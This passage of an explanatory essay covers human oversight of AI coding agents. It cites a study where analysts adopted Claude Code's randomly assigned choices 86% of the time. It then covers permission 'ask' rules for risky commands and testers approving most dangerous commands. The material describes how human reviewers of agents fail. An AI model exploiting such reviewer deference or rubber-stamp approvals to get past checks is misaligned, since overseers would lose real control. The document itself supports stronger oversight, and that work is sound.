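That knowledge helps only if the person uses it independently of the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour on questions with more than one reasonable answer. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with at most 50% expected by chance. None of the options was dangerous, so the trial did not measure missed harm, but it suggests that a person who has worked with the executor is not a fully separate judge.

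Claude Code lets a team combine the two kinds of reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user can write "ask" rules for particular actions, which still prompt a person in auto mode. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in manual mode by default. A team could write an ask rule for commands that touch its production database and leave the rest to auto mode. Such prompts would be rare, but that may not be enough, because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The team would also need to show the reviewer what the command will change, and perhaps choose someone who has not already spent hours working with the agent.
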